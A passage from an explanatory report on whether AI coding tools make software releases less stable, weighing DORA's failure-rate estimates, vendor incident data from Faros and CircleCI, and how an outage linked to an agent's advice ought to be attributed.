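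| Case | Releases | Fail rate | Hours to recover | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 50 | 5% | 4 | $1,000,000 |
| With AI | 56 | 6% | 4 | $1,344,000 |
| With AI and faster recovery | 56 | 6% | 1 | $336,000 |

The $344,000 increase is an illustration, because DORA assumed the rise from 5% to 6% rather than measured it. But the formula still shows the value of quick rollback. Recovering in just under three hours instead of four would cancel out the increase, and recovering in one hour would leave the company far better off than before.

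DORA expects the rise in instability to be temporary while teams adapt, and recommends small batches and strong version control in the meantime. It doesn't treat the instability as a reason to delay adopting AI (InfoQ, 2026). DORA may be right, but instability was higher among heavier AI users in both 2024 and 2025, even though throughput recovered.

### Incident counts from 2026

More recent figures come mostly from companies that sell tools for the problems they measure. Augment Code, which sells coding tools, cites data on 22,000 developers from Faros AI, which sells engineering measurements. Production incidents per merged pull request rose 242.7%. That is alarming if it is typical, but the figure covers all pull requests, so we can't tell from it whether agents' changes fail more often than people's. Faros also found that 31% more code reached users without review, which could explain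 part of the rise, whoever wrote the code.

CircleCI, which sells automated testing, has more encouraging figures. *Your AI software factory has an inventory problem*, published in its newsletter Confident Commit (2026), covers more than 22 million runs of automated checks in August 2026. The success rate on main code had recovered from a five-year low, and developers were fixing failures sooner. But these checks mostly run before a release, so the figures don't measure outages, and they too combine changes made by people with changes made by agents.

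Meta's figures for RADAR do link incidents to particular changes, but RADAR approves only low-risk ones. A fair comparison would match agents' and people's changes by size and part of the system, then compare how many incidents each group caused and how much harm they did.

Even then, someone would have to decide what counts as an AI incident. By Amazon's account, the outage came from a person's mistake and involved no AI-written code, but it wouldn't have happened without an agent's advice. A team that records only who wrote the code would attribute that outage to a human. The team would learn more if it also recorded what information the author relied on, how many users the fault affected, and how long it took to reverse.
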